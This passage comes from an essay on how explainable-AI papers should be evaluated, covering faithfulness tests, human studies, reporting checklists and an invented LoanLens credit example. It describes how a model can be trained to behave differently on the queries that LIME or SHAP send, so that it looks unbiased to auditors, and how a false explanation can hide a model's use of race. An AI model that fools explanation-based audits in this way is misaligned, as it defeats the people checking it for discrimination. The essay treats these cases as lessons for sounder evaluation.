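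Interviews suit questions about what people need from an explanation and how they misread it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a focus study with experts to work out what explanations should contain under the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law), a question that no accuracy score could have answered. *CoAX* (2026) started with a formative study in which people predicted a model's output with and without explanations. The researchers sorted the participants' reasoning into strategies before running a second study.

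A few interviews are enough to find common problems. If 30% of nurses misread an explanation in the same way, the chance that at least one of ten interviewees will misread it that way is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. With three interviewees, the chance is 66%, or 27% if only 10% of nurses make the mistake. A few interviews are much weaker evidence that an explanation works. If all three experts interviewed understand it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who would understand it extends down to 29%.

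Interviewers also have to justify when they stop. The usual standard is saturation, the point at which further interviews produce no new ideas. None of the 27 purely qualitative studies that Peters and Carman reviewed gave any reason for its sample size.

Interviews can be as open to inspection as experiments. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2025) provides transcripts of 39 interviews about a model that tells edible mushrooms from inedible ones. The participants were experts on fungi, students of data science, and students of the social sciences and humanities. It also includes the explanations the participants saw and the themes the researchers identified, so readers can check the researchers' interpretations against what participants said.

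It works best to run small studies before large ones, as medical researchers do. The sepsis team could interview ten nurses, fix whatever the nurses misread, run a pilot to see how much nurses and patients vary, and only then recruit the 208.

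## What a credible explainability paper should report

A paper that claims an explanation is true of a model and that nurses understand it needs both a computed test of faithfulness and an experiment with nurses. The test doesn't measure nurses' understanding, and even in a well-run experiment, an explanation can help nurses predict the model without being true of it.

### False explanations that convince people

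In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately built a false explanation that did well both with people and on a computed score. Their model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or reoffend. It used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The model was a readable set of rules, so the researchers knew how it worked. They generated other sets of rules that imitated its predictions, showed 41 law students either the real rules or one of the imitations, and asked each student whether she would trust the model enough to deploy it.

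| Rules the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The imitation could leave out race because other features in the data carried much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can omit a feature the model uses even when it agrees with the model on every prediction. For example, if two features always have the same value, an explanation that names only one of them can perfectly match a model that uses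 only the other.

Asking people whether they trust a model is a weak test, but a forward simulation test would probably have missed the problem too. Anyone who learned the false rules perfectly would correctly predict the model's output for 98.2% of ordinary defendants. A better check, which requires no participants, is to change only a defendant's race and rerun the model. Letting people explore the model's behavior may also help. Of six other students who could ask how the model treated different races and genders, only one trusted it.

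A dishonest developer can also tamper with the model itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but appears unbiased when explained with LIME or one version of SHAP. The attack works because those methods query the model with unnatural inputs, and the developer has trained the model to behave differently on them.

User ratings do little to distinguish sound explanations from random ones. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people rated sound explanations 5.37 out of 7 and random ones 4.71. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that people using a highly accurate classifier reported the same trust whether its explanations were truthful or random, although they followed its advice more often when the explanations were truthful.

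Faithful explanations can fail with people just as badly. Siu and colleagues tested specifications with exact meanings, yet people judged them correctly only 45% of the time.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that an evaluation should match the contribution a paper claims. The table applies this principle to four common claims and gives the minimum evidence for each.

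| Claim | Computed tests | Human test | Role of examples | Wording the evidence would justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful to the model | Change the inputs in several ways and compare the results with the explanation; repeat with a randomised model | None | Show the format and typical failures | "The attributions identify features whose replacement changes the output" |
| A named group understands it | The same tests | Members of the group predict the model on new cases, with a comparison group | Show what participants saw and misread | "Loan officers predicted the model better after studying the explanations" |
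| It helps that group with a named task | The same tests, if the paper credits the benefit to what people learned about the model | Members of the group do the task with the model's output, with or without explanations | Show cases where it helped and where it misled | "Loan officers approved fewer loans that defaulted" |
| A scientific finding about the model's internals | Intervene on the part in question; compare with random parts and a randomised network | None, if the paper promises nothing to other readers | Suggest the hypothesis | "Disabling these neurons lowers accuracy on round objects" |

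A paper that makes several of these claims needs the evidence for each. Every row includes examples, but never as the main evidence, and authors should say how they chose their examples.

A claim that people understand a model requires computed tests, because people can thoroughly learn a false account of it, as the law students might have done. A claim that an explanation is useful doesn't always require them. If highlighting random words makes people read hotel reviews more carefully and so judge them better, a paper can truthfully report that the highlighting improved their decisions, but not that it did so by helping them understand the model.

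Comparing an explanation with labels or regions that people marked in advance usually measures plausibility, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes. It does not count as a faithfulness test or a human test.

### Two checklists from 2026

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five questions for any explainability paper. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ten reporting items for papers that use feature attributions. The table groups the questions and items by subject.

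| Subject | Five-point checklist | Feature-attribution checklist |
|---|---|---|
| What the paper explains | A precise goal, tied to a use and a group of people | The model, the output, the features and how the paper displays them |
| How the method computes it | Not covered | Replacement values, sampling, mathematical guarantees, random seeds and approximation error |
| Faithfulness | Tests that fit the stated goal | At least one randomisation check, one faithfulness score and one stability score |
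| What could go wrong | An experiment that could refute the main claim | Known failures that apply in this setting |
| Practical use | A concrete application, and a test with people in the intended setting | Not covered |

Moshkovitz and colleagues say that research on counterfactual explanations passes the first item on their checklist because it has an exact goal, finding the smallest feasible change that would alter the prediction. Papers that extract "human-understandable concepts" without defining a concept fail that item. Using a picture as proof of faithfulness fails the third item, and "helps trust" is too vague for the fourth. Under the checklist, a computed score can replace people only if researchers have validated that score for the task. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five criteria, but note that earlier work has met each one separately.

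The feature-attribution checklist includes a filled-in example for a credit-risk model with 14 features. It lists the output (the probability of default), the 1,000 past records used as a reference, and a randomisation check that the method passed. It also notes that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the attributions understate their joint effect. The example fits in one paragraph, so such reporting need not take up much space. But it omits the stability score that the checklist requires. A lender could also complete every item without finding out whether a loan officer can use the 14 attributions.

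Both lists require authors to state exactly what they are explaining and to test faithfulness with more than pictures. They differ on human evidence mainly because their scopes differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats usefulness to people as a separate quantity, and elsewhere recommends testing with domain experts when the stakes are high.

Neither list covers how the authors chose their examples, whether a human study had a comparison group, or whether the title and abstract claim more than the results support. The five-point list also combines understanding and usefulness in one item, although a loan applicant can understand advice that she can't use. It also calls for human testing when a paper claims only faithfulness, which doesn't need it.

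Other fields have their own forms. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), for instance, offers a scorecard for AI systems that work with medical data.

### A worked example for loan officers

Suppose a team has developed LoanLens, which explains a bank's credit model by giving a number to each of the 14 items in a loan application. (The method and all its results are invented.) The draft abstract reads:

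> This paper presents LoanLens, an explainable AI method that helps loan officers understand credit decisions. LoanLens outperforms existing methods on standard benchmarks, and examples show that its explanations are clear and intuitive.

The abstract's claim that the method "helps loan officers understand" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify what the officers should be able to do. The team replaces it with two testable claims.

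The team's claim about the model is that LoanLens finds the items that matter to its predictions. To test this, the team takes 1,000 new applications and replaces the three items that LoanLens ranks highest with values from similar applicants. The predicted risk of default should change more than when the team replaces the top three from TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. Because income and the debt-to-income ratio overlap, the team treats them as one item. It repeats the test with values from randomly chosen applicants. It also runs LoanLens on a copy of the model trained on shuffled outcomes, which should produce very different attributions.

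The team claims that loan officers who study 20 past applications with LoanLens can then predict the model's answers on 20 new ones better than officers who study the same applications and answers without it. The team recruits 180 officers and randomly assigns them to three equal groups, one of which sees placebo explanations. It decides in advance that an improvement of ten percentage points would be worthwhile, and preregisters the plan.

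| Test | LoanLens | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted risk, values from similar applicants | 17 points | TreeSHAP 14, random items 5 | Passed |
| Change in predicted risk, values from random applicants | 21 points | TreeSHAP 18, random items 7 | Passed |
| Correlation with attributions from the shuffled model | 0.06 | Limit set in advance: 0.20 | Passed |
| Officers' correct predictions on new applications | 63% | No explanation 62%, placebo 61% | Failed |
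| Officers' rating of their own understanding, out of 7 | 5.6 | No explanation 4.2, placebo 5.3 | Secondary |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain over no explanation runs from −6 to +8 points, if answers from the same officer have a correlation of 0.1 and the choice of applications adds no further uncertainty. This excludes the ten-point improvement. The abstract should now read:

> This paper presents LoanLens, a feature-attribution method for credit models. On 1,000 new applications, replacing the three items LoanLens ranked highest changed the predicted risk by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for TreeSHAP. In a preregistered experiment, loan officers predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time after studying the attributions and 62% without them (95% interval for the difference −6 to +8 points). This fell short of the ten-point improvement we had set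 as worthwhile. Officers who saw the attributions still felt they understood the model better.

The word "explainable" is gone, and it should come out of the title too. The abstract should report the failed test because many people will read only the abstract, and a bank that read only about the 17 points might buy LoanLens for its officers. The paper is still worth publishing. The bank's developers might be able to use LoanLens to find faults in the model, but that claim would need its own test with developers.

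With ten officers per group instead of 60, the same percentages would give an interval from about −15 to +17 points. The abstract would then have to say that the experiment was too small to tell whether LoanLens helps.

If officers' predictions had instead improved but LoanLens had failed the faithfulness tests, the team could report the improvement for applications like those tested, but not that LoanLens shows what the model relies on. In that case, nobody should use LoanLens to look for discrimination.

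### What a claim about decisions would need

The LoanLens experiment tested predictions and did not measure whether officers make better loans. The fraud trial by Amarasinghe and colleagues, which found no evidence that explanations were useful, is a good model for testing whether explanations improve decisions. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. Two of the conditions were placebos, one showing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

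The researchers chose an outcome that reflects what mistakes cost the merchant. They estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the transaction, while wrongly blocking a customer costs 0.8 times its value, counting the risk of losing her future business. An approved legitimate sale is worth four times its value in the long run. The score is

lost revenue = cost of all mistakes / revenue possible with no mistakes.

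Suppose 15 of 100 purchases, each worth $100, are fraudulent. An analyst who misses five frauds and blocks five honest customers is 90% accurate and loses $1,900 of a possible $34,000, or 5.6%. An analyst who catches every fraud but blocks 15 honest customers is 85% accurate but loses $1,200, or 3.5%. Loan officers face a similar imbalance, since a default usually costs a bank more than a missed customer.

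| What the analysts saw | Lost revenue | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
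| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest losses, but neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone, so their confidence would have given a misleadingly good impression of LIME.

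The abstract should reflect the trial's weaknesses. Three analysts can't represent the whole profession, and they all worked through the conditions in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparisons. The abstract can fairly report no evidence of a benefit for these analysts, but it shouldn't claim that explanations don't help fraud analysts in general.

### Objections that narrow the requirement

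Some explanations are for specialists who study how models work. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research of this kind from their criticism if its main goal is scientific understanding, and Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for scientific discovery. Both exceptions are reasonable, but neither applies if a paper also claims that its features will help auditors or let developers control the model. A true finding about a model's internals may not be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders steered models less well than simpler methods did.

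Another objection is that early testing can lead researchers to abandon a promising method, which might fail with users only because its display is clumsy. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept tests without people while a method is immature. Immaturity is a good reason to postpone both the experiment and the claim that the method is explainable. Suh and colleagues compare untested explanations with drugs, which no company would sell without clinical trials. The comparison also supports publishing early research, since a company can publish results from mice as long as it doesn't present them as results from patients.

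Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a broader version of this objection, that deep learning also advanced through trial and error before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning's progress was clear because its predictions measurably improved. Explanation methods lack such a clear measure of progress, so more trial and error could add to the confusion.

Faithfulness may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer. For her, a paper can leave out the faithfulness tests if it claims only to improve her reliance on the AI, but then the human test has to carry the whole claim. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) offers a suitable measure:

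false trust = wrong answers that people accept / all answers that people accept.

In one experiment, explanations from a language model led people to accept more answers. False trust was much higher with explanations that only supported the answer, and lowest when people saw both its merits and its flaws. This fits evidence cited by Herrewijnen and colleagues that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

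A paper should report the share of right answers that people accept, as well as their false trust. If an AI gets 70 of 100 questions right and a user accepts only five answers, all of them right, her false trust is zero, but she has rejected 65 right answers.

Mathematical proofs can replace some computed tests, but only for the property they cover. Many attribution methods come with a proof that the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its output on a reference input. In the model f = 3a + 2b again, with a = b = 1 and a reference of 0, crediting 2.5 to each feature gives the right total of 5, even though a contributes 3 and b contributes 2. A proof also doesn't replace a test with people, because an applicant can misread the bank's advice even if the bank can prove that raising her balance to $14,000 would get her the loan.

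### Objections that fail

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-wrote the five-point checklist, has long argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer such models where they are feasible. An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, so its developer doesn't have to test whether the explanation is faithful. The developer still has to test the model with people, although some authors conclude otherwise, because Moshkovitz and colleagues define these models partly by their "human-scale complexity", and whether a model is simple enough depends on the group using it.

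Studies with people give weak support to claims that a method is explainable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight weights of a linear model predicted its output less well than people who saw none. Siu and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy from decision trees, a format that many researchers call intrinsically interpretable. They also describe a study in which students on a formal specification course recognised the symbols of a specification language 89% of the time but correctly interpreted incomplete operations only 63% of the time.

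Nauta and colleagues report another objection, that user studies are biased towards simple explanations that match people's expectations, and so penalise methods that reflect the model more accurately. This is a good reason not to use people's opinions as evidence of faithfulness. It is a weaker objection to tests in which people predict the model's output, because the model determines the right answer. If people predict better from a simple explanation than from an accurate but complicated one, the simple one has helped them more, and the computed tests will show what it leaves out. Suh and colleagues add that the datasets used to measure AI accuracy also contain human biases, but researchers don't treat this as a reason to stop testing accuracy.

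Human studies can be slow and expensive, which is the most common complaint about them, but some cost little. Siu and colleagues paid each participant $5 plus $0.67 for every correct answer, with a $25 prize for the best score. At the average score, that comes to about $900 for all 62 people, not counting the researchers' time. Professionals cost more; paying 180 loan officers $100 each would come to $18,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest giving experts a simpler or partial version of the real task, which shortens the sessions and makes more experts willing to take part.

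A team that can't afford a user study can still publish its evidence that LoanLens is faithful to the credit model, without making untested claims about loan officers in the abstract.
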